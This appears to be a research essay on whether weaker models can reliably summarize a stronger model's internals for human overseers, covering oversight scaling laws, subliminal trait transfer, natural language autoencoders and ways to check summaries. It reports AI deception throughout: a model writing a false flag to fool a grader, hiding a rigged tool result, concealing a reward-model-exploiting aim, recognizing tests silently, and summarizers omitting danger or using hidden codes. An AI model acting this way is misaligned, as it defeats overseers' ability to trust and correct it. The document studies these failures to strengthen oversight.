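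Judging a feature's importance takes a different ability from describing it. A summarizer may describe a feature correctly but not think of what the target could do with it, and a weaker model will presumably think of fewer possibilities. This loss is easier to repair because the correct label still exists. A reviewer can search for it, or instruct the summarizer to report everything related to tests, passwords or monitoring, whether or not it seems important. That instruction makes the summary longer and adds more harmless items.

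The judgement can be difficult even when all the words are familiar. Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to what appears to be the case of the rigged tool, in which Claude Opus 4.6 kept its own answer of 491 and ignored the tool's 492. "Hiding" appeared before the tool returned anything, and "secret" appeared just after the wrong result. They trace "hiding" to the model's instructions, which described its tool calls as private. A summarizer that overlooked those instructions might report that the model had planned the deception from the start, while one that relied on them too much might dismiss "secret" as well.

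Nobody seems to have measured how often a weaker summarizer recognizes a fact but omits it as unimportant. Labelling studies can't measure this because they score every label and never ask the model to choose among them.

### Fifty dangerous features among ten million

A made-up case shows how these losses add up. A target has 10 million labelled features, of which 50 are dangerous. The summarizer condenses them in three rounds, from features to families, from families to topics, and from topics to a page. If it keeps a share r of the dangerous features in each round, the number left at the end is:

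50 × r³

If each feature survives or disappears independently of the others, the chance that at least one survives is:

1 − (1 − r³)⁵⁰

| Share kept in each round | Dangerous features left | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 36 | almost exactly 100% |
| 70% | about 17 | more than 99.9999% |
| 40% | about 3 | 96% |

By this calculation, a weak summarizer is hardly worse than a strong one. It omits many more features, but the reviewer needs only one to start asking questions, and the summary almost surely includes some warning even at 70%.

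The calculation depends heavily on the misses being independent. If all 50 features express one concept that the summarizer lacks, it will probably mislabel all of them in the first round, and the reviewer will get no warning, even if there are 5,000 such features instead of 50. If a weak summarizer has a 20% chance of lacking the concept and a strong one has a 5% chance, those are roughly the chances of getting no warning. In practice, the misses are probably neither fully independent nor all due to one missing concept, because dangerous features are likely to be related but some may involve familiar words such as "secret".

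A reviewer also has to find the surviving warnings among the false ones. If the summarizer wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless features, it produces about 10,000 false flags. With 36 real flags, about one flag in 280 is real, and with 17, about one in 590. A reviewer who checked 60 flags at random in an hour would have about a 19% chance of finding a real one if there were 36, and about a 10% chance if there were 17. Later rounds could remove many of the false flags, but each time the summarizer becomes stricter, it risks dropping real ones too. A weaker summarizer will generally face a worse trade-off because it is less able to tell real flags from false ones.

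### The gap grows while overseers check the summarizer

Overseers need time to establish that a model is trustworthy enough to write summaries, and other models keep improving in the meantime. In *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the research organization Epoch AI gives OpenAI's model of that name a score of 167 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. GPT-5 scored 150 thirteen months earlier, in August 2025.

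Suppose overseers had chosen GPT-5 as their summarizer when it came out and had taken those thirteen months to check it. At the start, it would have matched OpenAI's best model. By the time they approved it, it would have been 17 points behind, even though GPT-5 had not changed.

The gap would then keep growing until a replacement was ready. At the same pace of about 1.3 points a month, it would reach 34 points if checking a successor took another thirteen months. If overseers started checking a new model every six months, without waiting for the previous check to finish, the gap would peak at about 25 points. Faster checks would also keep the gap smaller, but they would give overseers less reason to trust the model.

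These figures are only an illustration, because the index doesn't measure skill at summarizing. A 17-point difference could matter a great deal for that task or hardly at all. Overseers might also prefer a much smaller model than the best one available, and the gap would then be large from the start.

### How oversight has held up across capability gaps

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the chances of an overseer change with its ability and its opponent's. They had language models play four games, in which a model they call the Guard tries to stop or catch another called Houdini. Each model got a separate Elo rating, the kind used in chess, for each role. The Guard's chance of winning is:

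p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

E_G and E_H are the two ratings. A Guard has a 50% chance of winning if the ratings are equal, and wins about 9% of the time if its rating is 400 points lower. The paper then compares these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers.

In Mafia, villagers try to identify a killer among them. In Debate, a judge decides between two models that argue for opposite answers to a question. In Backdoor Code, an inspector looks for hidden malicious behaviour in a program. In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company. The last column of the table gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the final target's general rating is 400 points above the first overseer's.

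| Game | Guard's skill as general ability rises | Houdini's skill as general ability rises | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises faster than Houdini's | Rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | Rises | Stays flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Almost flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

The result for Debate is unimpressive, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. All four figures are estimates from lines fitted to the ratings, not results of contests with a 400-point rating gap. They also allow for several steps of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the researchers multiplied the steps' chances of success and chose the number of steps that gave the highest overall chance.

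None of the games involves summarizing internals. Backdoor Code is the closest, since the Guard has to find something hidden in material it can read in full. Stronger Houdinis did better mainly because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to get past the Guard than those from weaker models. That is mildly good news for a weak summarizer, though the researchers say that many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person.

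In Debate, the judge doesn't see the article the question is based on, much as a reviewer with a summary doesn't see the internals. But the debaters choose their words to persuade the judge. A target model doesn't normally shape its activations to persuade a summarizer, so summarizing could be easier than these games. It could also be harder, because activations are much less like ordinary text than a debate or a program is. The models in the games were also instructed to deceive and had not learned to do so in training.

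The percentages therefore shouldn't be taken as estimates for summaries. The variation between games is more likely to carry over. A better overseer had a clear advantage in three of the games and almost none in the fourth, so results from one kind of oversight are a poor guide to another. For reading activations, *Universal Activation Verbalizer* found only modest gains from increasing the reader's size beyond 4 billion parameters.

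### Could a weak summarizer catch up?

The best argument that it could is that describing a thing is often easier than doing it. Engels and colleagues have a model of skill that helps to show when this would be enough. They suggest that skill at a particular task depends on general ability g in three stages:

- skill = E₁, if g is below a threshold g₁
- skill = E₁ + α(g − g₁), if g is between g₁ and g₂
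- skill = E₂, if g is above g₂

Below an ability level g₁, a model can't do the task at all, and a little more ability doesn't help. Above a higher level, g₂, it already does the task as well as possible. This pattern appeared in a simple counting game with a known winning strategy. The weakest models all played badly, and models that had found the strategy didn't improve with greater ability.

A small model can probably label a feature that responds to full stops about as well as any model could, so nothing is lost by using it, however much stronger the model it describes. Labelling a feature for an unfamiliar mathematical error may be beyond it. If most features are easy, the average quality of its labels will be high even if its labels for the few hard features are poor. A danger that involved those few features would be the hardest for the summarizer to report.

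More computation can help a weaker summarizer catch some of what it would otherwise miss. It could read each set of passages several times and compare its answers, or go through the labels once for each question on a reviewer's list. This should help most with facts that it recognized but dismissed, because a different question can make the same fact look important. It helps less with concepts that the summarizer lacks.

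Fine-tuning can add a missing ability. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* tests a reader trained to answer questions about a text's broad category or gist. Its BERTScore on factual questions was 0.143. Further training on factual questions raised this to 0.366 but lowered its score on the original questions from 0.314 to 0.195. A reader trained on all the questions together did well on both kinds, scoring 0.361 on the factual questions and 0.314 on the rest.

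That is a large improvement without a larger reader, but it came from training on the same kind of question as the test. To train a reader on an unfamiliar concept, somebody would first have to notice the concept and write examples. The trained readers also did better on concrete questions about people and places than on abstract ones, and reviewers' questions about a target's aims are mostly abstract.

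## Does a weaker summarizer remove the need to trust a strong one?

A weaker summarizer will miss some of what a stronger one could have reported. Overseers would accept that loss only if they gained enough in trust. The argument that they do has three premises:

1. A strong summarizer could mislead reviewers, most easily by leaving things out.
2. Reviewers could not tell that it had done so.
3. A weaker model is less able to mislead them, or less inclined to.

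If all of these are true, reviewers have good reason to prefer the weaker model, but they may still depend on a strong one. To rule that out, the argument needs a further premise:

4. The weaker model does not rely on anything from a strong model that the overseers distrust.

This last premise is easy to overlook. A strong model may have written the summarizer's training data, chosen its evidence or supplied its starting weights, but people tend to picture the summarizer in isolation.

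### Misleading by omission

*Deceptive Automated Interpretability* (Lermen, Dziemian and Pérez-Campanero Antolín, 2025) showed that language models, mostly acting on instructions, can write misleading feature explanations that pass an automated overseer. The nearest evidence on whether a model would do this without instructions comes from other tasks. During the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, researchers examined a training transcript in which the model was told not to use macros but used one anyway, and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their activation reader on the transcript, the descriptions mentioned a grader and a way to mislead it. The line was false, but the motive is only the activation reader's interpretation. A summarizer that treated its reviewer as a grader might have similar reasons to withhold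 bad news.

The model could hide dangerous features without writing anything false, because the links in a summary don't show what the summary omits. Reviewers could search the feature labels, but if the same model had written the labels and mislabelled the dangerous features, they would have to compare labels with passages. If 50 of 10 million features were dangerous, a random check of 1,000 labels would have about a 0.5% chance of including one. For an even chance, reviewers would need to check about 139,000 labels, which would take more than 2,300 hours at a minute each. Better checks exist, but the second premise holds for a reviewer who has only the summary and its links.

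### Too weak to mislead, or unwilling to

Overseers might trust a model because it couldn't mislead them if it tried, or because it wouldn't try. These two kinds of trust need different evidence.

A summarizer has to recognize that a feature is dangerous before it can warn anyone about it or deliberately leave it out. If overseers trust a model because it is too weak to hide the feature on purpose, it is also too weak to report the danger. They want a summarizer that can recognize danger but would be caught if it hid it.

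Such a model is possible, because getting away with it is harder than leaving something out once. Labelling involves a very large number of separate calls, and a summarizer with no memory between them would have to make the same decision every time. If it slips and writes an honest label with probability q on each call, the chance that it hides all n related features is:

(1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose a model tries to hide 50 related features by mislabeling them, but sometimes slips and labels one honestly. A weak model that slips 5% of the time would hide all 50 in about 8% of cases, while a strong model that slips 0.1% of the time would do so in about 95%. These figures are made up, real slips would not be independent, and a reviewer would still have to notice the honest label. But the example shows how a weak model could fail to hide every feature even when it can identify which ones to hide.

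Overseers can test fairly directly whether a weak model can hide features from them. They can instruct it to hide a feature they already know about, train it to do this as well as it can, and count how often it gets past their checks. The result holds only for those checks and for a model working without help, so it doesn't apply if the weak model can get advice from a stronger one.

Good motives are harder to establish, and being weak doesn't produce them. A carelessly trained small model may have worse motives than a large one. The main evidence is how a model behaves in tests, which is less convincing when the model can tell it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their reader to Claude Opus 4.6 in 16 evaluations. In ten of them, the reader's descriptions suggested that the model recognized a test in more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those ten it never mentioned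 this in its output. A weaker model probably recognizes fewer tests, so its good behaviour in them should count for more, but this is a guess because the researchers ran this experiment only on Opus 4.6.

The third premise is therefore plausible but needs qualifying. A weaker model would find it harder to sustain a deception, and its motives may be easier to test. But it could still leave out a single important fact, and its weakness gives no assurance about where its motives came from.

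### What a model can inherit from another

A model's motives depend on its training data, and other models now write much of that data. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pass on a trait through text unrelated to the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. In one example, they instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the outputs that contained nothing but numbers and trained a student model on them. The student often came to prefer owls too. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in a small open model.

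How strongly the trait transfers depends on the training method. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher. The students named the cat as their favourite animal 3% of the time when all their weights were updated, but 87% of the time when only the smallest possible LoRA was trained. This is inconvenient because a light update like LoRA might seem the safer way to turn a trusted model into a summarizer, and *Universal Activation Verbalizer* trained its reader this way. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the whole effect to LoRA, but that seems too strong, because Feng and colleagues also got transfer without it when they used far more data.

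The relation between teacher and student matters at least as much. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer through numbers between models with different starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo tested for it more thoroughly in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), using small models from two families, Pythia and OLMo. They counted a run as successful if the student gave the teacher's favorite animal a higher probability than any student in a control group did.

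| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median rise in probability | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points | 98.9 points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points | 61.1 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points | 44.8 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points | 18.9 points |

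The rises are in percentage points and cover only the successful runs. Some of those successes are luck, but there were 774 between the two families, and chance alone would rarely have produced more than 229. So a summarizer from a different family is much less likely to pick up a trait from the target's data, but some risk remains.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests a reason for the difference. The researchers took the direction that represents a trait in one model's activations and checked whether it helped that model predict text from a teacher with the trait. Across ten traits, it helped most reliably when the text came from the same model. Much of the influence seems to depend on directions specific to each model.

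Overseers therefore face a trade-off. Privileged access also depends on shared representations, so a close relative of the target will probably read it best but is also the most exposed to its influence. A small model from the target's own family may be exposed in another way. Tang and colleagues note that developers commonly train small models to match a larger model's next-token probabilities, and in their experiments this passed on preferences more consistently than training on numbers did. If the trusted model was trained on the target's probabilities in this way, its summaries are hardly independent evidence about the target.

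Labels and summaries are also richer than lists of numbers. Feng and colleagues describe experiments in which a teacher with a preference, such as for the United Kingdom, answered ordinary instructions. A judge model that knew the preference removed any answer with even a subtle sign of it, but students still picked up the preference, including students from other model families. Traces of it had probably stayed in the wording. A summarizer trained on a strong model's labels is closer to this case than to the number lists.

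None of this shows that a summarizer would learn to conceal things. Most of the experiments transferred a liking for an animal or a country, and a habit of leaving certain findings out of summaries is more complicated. But the experiments do show that filtering a strong model's text for suspicious content isn't enough to make it safe to train on.

### Starting summaries written by a strong model

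Anthropic's activation readers depend more obviously on another model's writing, because their training starts from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote without seeing any activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this introduces "unknown biases". To limit these, they used mostly ordinary text instead of conversations, where Opus might have had opinions about how an assistant should behave. They did not study the effect carefully.

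Zhang and Turner (2026) tested how much such summaries matter in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders*. They trained autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and varied only what Claude wrote for the first stage. In one version, every summary ended with a call for the destruction of Carthage, borrowed from the Roman senator Cato. The verbalizer learned to add the sentence every time, but reinforcement learning removed it completely within about the first 100 of roughly 780 steps. In another version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the wording itself. Carthage still appeared in 9% of descriptions after 100 steps and in 0.6% after 200. Descriptions have a length limit, and words that don't vary with the activation take up room without helping the reconstructor.

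False summaries were much harder to remove. Zhang and Turner had Claude write untrue statements related to each text, and compared the result with that of normal training. Claude Opus 4.8 judged how many of the claims in the descriptions were true of the text.

| Starting summaries | Variance explained, before and after reinforcement learning | True claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.61 → 0.70 | 21% → 7.6% |
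| Deliberately false | 0.33 → 0.68 | 0.08% → 0.7% |

The version that began with falsehoods ended up almost as good at rebuilding activations, although nearly everything it wrote was still untrue. Normal training also made the descriptions less accurate. A few true details may account for most of the reconstruction quality. Claude usually quoted the last words of a text correctly even when told to make everything false, and an autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of each summary reached 0.67. The false claims may also have varied with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor could learn.

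So training removes a slant that is useless for reconstruction, but it can leave falsehoods that help with it or do it no harm. These falsehoods are a concern if the model that writes the starting summaries has something to hide. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the result comes from one small model trained on a fifth of the usual documents. Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 was far more accurate, with 64% of its claims about themes and 24% of its claims about specific details holding up.

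### Evidence chosen by a strong model

An honest summarizer can only describe what it receives. Patel and colleagues had GPT-5.4 choose the most interesting of 1,000 attribution graphs, and people looked at ten. If GPT-5.4 had deliberately kept one of the others from them, an honest summary of those ten would not have helped. Selection can also influence a model's training. In a method Feng and colleagues describe, researchers use a teacher model's probabilities to pick pairs of answers from an existing collection. A student trained on those pairs can acquire the teacher's bias, even though the teacher writes nothing.

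Slanting an explanation through the choice of passages is easier to prevent than the other problems, because ordinary code can choose the passages, just as it can prune a circuit. Passages can also be left out. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) describes a model that explains a feature from its direction alone, using an adapter if the feature belongs to another model. Nobody can then slant the result by choosing passages, but the explanations the model learned from could still have been slanted.

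The target's influence on the summarizer may be the hardest to exclude. If the summarizer reads transcripts as well as features, it reads text the target wrote, and a strong target might be able to persuade a weak summarizer that something is harmless. Overseers could have one model summarize the internals without seeing the transcript and another summarize the transcript, then look for disagreements. But the first model would lack some of the context that makes features easy to interpret.

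### Can an objective take the place of trust?

Overseers could reward a summarizer only for text that contains what they need, instead of looking for one they can trust. Natural language autoencoders are an attempt at this. The verbalizer is a copy of the target, so it is strong enough to deceive and shares motives with the target, but its reward depends on how accurately the target's activation can be rebuilt from its text. If the activation represents a plan to mislead the user, mentioning the plan should make the rebuilt activation more accurate, and hiding it should lower the verbalizer's reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suggest that verbalizers "may report honestly even if the target model would have been dishonest".

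Some evidence supports this. A reader of this kind revealed the macro case, although the target had written the opposite. The researchers also tested a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that others had trained to have a hidden aim. It had learned from invented documents that reward models, which score its answers, have certain biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. It had also learned to exploit these biases without disclosing it. The autoencoder started from this same model and trained only on generic text, but its descriptions began to mention biases of reward models, and some named the fictional study. AI agents that could read the descriptions worked out the underlying cause without access to the model's training data. Agents with a sparse autoencoder didn't do reliably better than agents without one.

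This is the best evidence that a copy of a secretive model can reveal its secret. But the model had learned to hide the secret from users, not from activation readers, and the result depended on the layer. An autoencoder that read a later layer mentioned some of the individual biases but not the idea behind them.

One reason not to rely on the objective alone is that it applies only to the training text, and about 95% of that text for the Claude autoencoders resembled ordinary pretraining data. The verbalizer gets little or no direct reward for describing the target's deceptive moments honestly, so overseers have to hope that its honesty on ordinary text carries over.

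The objective also doesn't fix what the words mean. Suppose π is a rule for rewriting descriptions that can be undone, such as swapping "deception" and "caution" wherever they occur. If the verbalizer V applies the rule and the reconstructor R reverses it, the rebuilt activation is:

R(π⁻¹(π(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

Here h is the original activation. The error is exactly the same, so reconstruction can't favour the honest wording over the swapped one. Something else has to, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points to the starting summaries and to a penalty for drifting away from them. With the penalty, the reward is roughly:

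reward = −‖h − R(V(h))‖² − β × KL(V, V₀)

V₀ is the verbalizer after the first stage, KL measures how far V's choice of words has moved from V₀'s, and β sets the weight of this penalty. The penalty keeps the descriptions in fluent English, but it would preserve a misleading vocabulary just as strongly, so trusting the copy partly requires trusting whoever wrote the starting summaries.

Even with honest vocabulary, a single false claim barely increases the verbalizer's reconstruction error. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested this by taking descriptions from a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B and falsifying one claim, for example by changing "trademark" to "copyright". The autoencoder's own reconstructor then converted the original and falsified versions into vectors, which were compared with the real activation. The original description gave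 the closer vector in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations, but in only 60.2% of comparisons with falsified versions (standard error 6.7 points; chance is 50%). On average, falsifying one claim increased the error by 0.06 degrees, compared with about 24 degrees for using the description of a different conversation.

Denamganaï tested only claims that could be checked against the conversation, using 35 conversations and one small model. Results could be better or worse for claims about plans or intentions. He proposes adding a reward for distinguishing true accounts from similar false ones. This should help, but it requires knowing which accounts are true, and nobody knows that about a target's hidden intentions.

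Shared priors are another problem. Denamganaï points out that the verbalizer in his experiment starts from the same base model as the target and so shares its background knowledge and expectations. If the activation represents France, the verbalizer might add Paris from its own training, whether or not the activation also represents Paris. He cites another study in which verbalizers often reported their own knowledge instead of the target's. Shared priors could also hide a flaw in the target. If the target treats flattery as normal politeness, the verbalizer probably does too, and it might just describe a flattering reply as "polite".

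Finally, the verbalizer and the reconstructor could develop a hidden code, writing text that looks like ordinary English but carries information people can't see. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think enough training would probably produce one, though they found little sign of it in their own autoencoders. Denamganaï found only a small effect that such a code might explain in a paraphrase test. He also reports Anurin's finding that one model's reconstructor can use descriptions written by another model's verbalizer, though this loses 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Most of the content therefore seems to be in plain language so far.

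### Four summarizers compared

Using an earlier version of the target is a compromise between a separate model and a full copy. The main evidence for it comes from experiments with models that conceal a word. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied readers trained on four original models, unchanged, to twelve fine-tuned copies, each of which hinted at a secret word without writing it. The readers' descriptions stated the word at 14% to 27% of token positions. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that further training on the differences between original and fine-tuned models improved recovery of the word, even for models left out of that training. In both cases, fine-tuning introduced the secret, so the earlier version did not have it. A reader may share any flaw that the earlier version already had.

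| Summarizer | What overseers must trust | What is likely to be lost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker separate model | Its motives, or its inability to deceive; the source of its training data; the choice of evidence | Concepts it lacks; details lost in translation between models | A 4B reader came close to a 12B target reading itself, but both were poor on details; *SAEVerbalizer* explains another model's features through an adapter |
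| Earlier version of the target | That the flaw arose later, and that nothing harmful came from the shared base | Whatever later training changed most | Secret words appeared at 14–27% of positions in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* |
| Copy of the target trained on reconstruction | The objective, the starting summaries and the absence of a hidden code | Anything that adds little to reconstruction; true details mixed with false ones | It exposed a hidden aim for Fraser-Taliente and colleagues; false descriptions rebuilt activations almost as well for Zhang and Turner |
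| Stronger separate model | The motives of a model more capable than the target | Least from lack of ability, but it is still an outsider | GPT-4 labelled GPT-2's neurons with modest success; a 70B Llama explained an 8B one worse than its close relatives did |

The table can't rank the four options by accuracy because its rows come from different tests, but it does show that every option requires some trust. The stronger model is the hardest to justify, since it would need an audit itself. The copy trained on reconstruction has the best record of finding something a model was hiding. A weaker separate model has the best claim to independence, but it has no comparable result.

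Overseers could also combine the first and third options by training a weak model from another family as the verbalizer. It would share fewer motives with the target, and the reconstruction error would penalize some omissions. Overseers would still need starting summaries, which people or another trusted model could write. Writing them would be slow, since Claude normally summarizes around 500,000 snippets, according to Zhang and Turner.

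### Reduced and moved, but not removed

A weaker summarizer reduces the need for trust, because a model that can't plan a consistent deception over thousands of calls is less dangerous in this role than one that can, even if nobody is sure of its motives. Overseers must still trust the people and models that made the summarizer and chose its evidence. This is still a gain, because overseers can inspect a fixed set of training labels and rerun a selection program, but they can't check a strong model's intentions in this way. If a strong model wrote the labels, though, inspecting them may not reveal everything the summarizer learns from them. The premise about independence therefore holds only if overseers choose a summarizer from another model family, keep the target's output out of its training data and use ordinary code to select the evidence. Each of these steps is likely to reduce accuracy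 somewhat.

An honest summarizer can also leave reviewers worse informed than they think. Lermen and colleagues mention a feature in a public sparse autoencoder labeled "Portuguese events". Another researcher found that the feature was relevant to cyberattacks and that removing it made the model worse at them. Probably nobody meant to mislead anyone, but a reviewer looking for dangerous abilities would have passed over the feature.

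Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a target has a dangerous flaw. If the summarizer would report such a flaw 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm, a clean summary lowers the chance to about 1.1%. If it would report the flaw only 30% of the time, a clean summary lowers the chance to about 7.2%, which is only slightly better than the 10% that would remain if the summarizer always concealed the flaw. A reviewer who trusts the weak summarizer's honesty and takes its competence for granted would therefore estimate the risk at about a seventh of its true level.

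## How can a reviewer tell whether a summary is good enough to rely on?

When a summary reports no flaws, a reviewer needs to know how often the summarizer would have reported a flaw if there had been one. Overseers have to test the summarizer to find out, because it can write the same summary whether it missed a flaw or there was none to find. The easier tests catch false statements, and the more laborious ones begin to catch omissions.

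### Following the links to the evidence

A reviewer can open the link behind a claim and see whether the evidence supports it. Anthropic's tests of natural language autoencoders, published in May 2026, suggest roughly how often this would expose an error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then picked out the claims that could be checked against the text and judged whether each was true.

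*How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that broad claims were true more often than specific ones. For a passage about Korean history, a broad claim might be that the text concerns the records of the Joseon dynasty, and a specific one that it mentions a king named Jungjong. Claims about themes were true 64% of the time, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for details. Most of the false claims were still related to the passage. A reviewer should therefore read such descriptions for their themes and treat any name or quotation as unconfirmed.

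Haiku 4.5 put some claims in the wrong category, so these percentages are approximate. This is still one of the few cases in which a weaker model helped check an account of a stronger model's internals. But Haiku only compared two English texts, which is much easier than reading activations.

Descriptions of smaller models did worse in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026), which checked the four autoencoders Anthropic released for open models. One judge model counted the claims in each description that the source text contradicted or didn't support. Another saw only the description and had to answer questions about the source text, then pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates.

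| Target | Questions answered correctly | Right continuation picked | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

A description can evidently be useful even if most of its claims are unsupported. In one case, the text gave the real name of a singer called Jonn Hart. The description included three wrong names, but it correctly showed that the text gave someone's real name.

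Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly the same as reconstruction improved. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. The measures differ because Lek and colleagues also count claims that the text neither supports nor contradicts. Still, neither result is evidence that better reconstruction makes descriptions more truthful.

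Checking a summary against the text is also of limited use because the claims reviewers most want, such as those about plans and motives, often don't appear there. When a description mentioned a rabbit before the target model had written the word, a strict judge would have called the claim unsupported. Nobody knows whether claims about plans and motives are wrong as often as claims about the text.

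Overseers also should not simply reward summarizers for supported claims, because the summaries may become vaguer. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) penalized false claims throughout the training of an autoencoder for Qwen3-8B. False claims fell, apparently because the descriptions became vaguer. For a passage about a Korean-language event, apparently at Cornell, the ordinary autoencoder placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola Chicago, while the penalized one described an academic event, probably at a university. A reviewer who scored the two by their share of true claims would prefer the second, though it is hardly more informative. Penalizing false claims only in a short final phase of training made the descriptions more accurate and just slightly vaguer.

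### Testing a description against its activation

A reviewer can also check a summary with an autoencoder's reconstructor, which rebuilds the activation from the description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims from descriptions one at a time and measured how much worse the rebuilt activation became. Deleting true claims worsened it more, on average, than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated false claims. These differences were noisy on individual transcripts, so a reviewer can't use the test to decide whether a particular claim is true.

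The researchers also tested whether the verbalizer was encoding hidden information in its choice or order of words, which rewording should destroy. They paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. Each change reduced reconstruction quality only a little, and the loss did not grow during training. This is decent evidence against a code that depends on exact wording. These tests would not detect a verbalizer that consistently wrote "caution" for "deception", because the swap would survive a paraphrase.

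Cutting the descriptions to two or three sentences hurt reconstruction much more. Shortening a text leaves information out, so this drop isn't evidence of a code. But it matters for anyone planning to condense thousands of descriptions into a page, because even this first cut removed a good deal of what the reconstructor was using.

Checking whether claims are repeated takes less work. The researchers ran the autoencoder on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims that appeared at several positions were more often true. Even a very weak summarizer could count repetitions, but it couldn't tell whether a claim was repeated because it was true or because the autoencoder produced it regardless of the text. For example, before reinforcement learning, the autoencoder trained on Cato's sentence about Carthage repeated that sentence in every description.

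All checks based on reconstruction are limited because a description can identify an activation without saying what the activation contains. Denamganaï cites a result by Chalnev, who independently built a similar system. Its descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the round trip from activation to description and back worked, not that the descriptions were good.

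### Predicting behaviour that nobody has seen yet

A good account of the target should help people predict something new. To test a single label, overseers can have a model write new texts that fit the label and check whether the feature activates on them. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia had labelled as web development instructions. Texts written to fit that label did not activate the feature, which responded instead to the programming language Dart. Texts written from the corrected label activated it strongly. Another feature had the plausible label "third-person singular verbs" but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

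Predicting the behaviour of the whole model is harder. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to find odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and edit the prompts until they found what influenced it. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 answers. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but it didn't use them as a maximum and minimum. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 answers.

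The researchers then gave another AI, the predictor, the original transcript and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some predictors could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of these tools improved the predictions. The result was similar with predictors from three companies and after an AI spent a night searching for better prompts and settings.

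The tools usually mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. Among the edits that did change the behaviour, the autoencoder's output explicitly stated a cause for only 0.6%. A summarizer working from such output would have to guess the causes, and a reviewer couldn't easily tell those guesses from findings.

This is the most discouraging result so far for summaries of internals, but it is limited evidence about weak models. The main predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, was far more capable than the targets and could probably work out a lot from the transcript alone. A weaker reader has more to gain from information about the internals. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. With nearly all of 32 wordings of the question, Qwen did better from descriptions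 of its own activations than from the text. Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when both had only the text. Information about the internals may therefore help most when overseers have no strong model they trust to read the transcripts, which is the situation the proposal is meant for.

Explanations can also make a good predictor worse. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour and gave the explanations to other models. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Such claims might also mislead an expert reviewer.

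When a summary attributes the target's behavior to something in the prompt, overseers can test the claim by editing the prompt and running the target again. An investigation of this kind cost $1 to $2 with Opus, and less than a tenth as much with a cheaper model. A weak trusted model could propose the edits, because a poor suggestion wastes a little money but doesn't change how the target responds. The method doesn't help when overseers can't cleanly add or remove the supposed cause, such as the target's belief that it is being tested.

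### Changing what the summary names

Overseers can instead change the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with instructions containing a formula that rewarded even numbers. When a user asked for a random odd number, Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward, but the autoencoder's descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and altered Opus 4.6's activation to match, as they had when they changed "rabbit" to "mouse".

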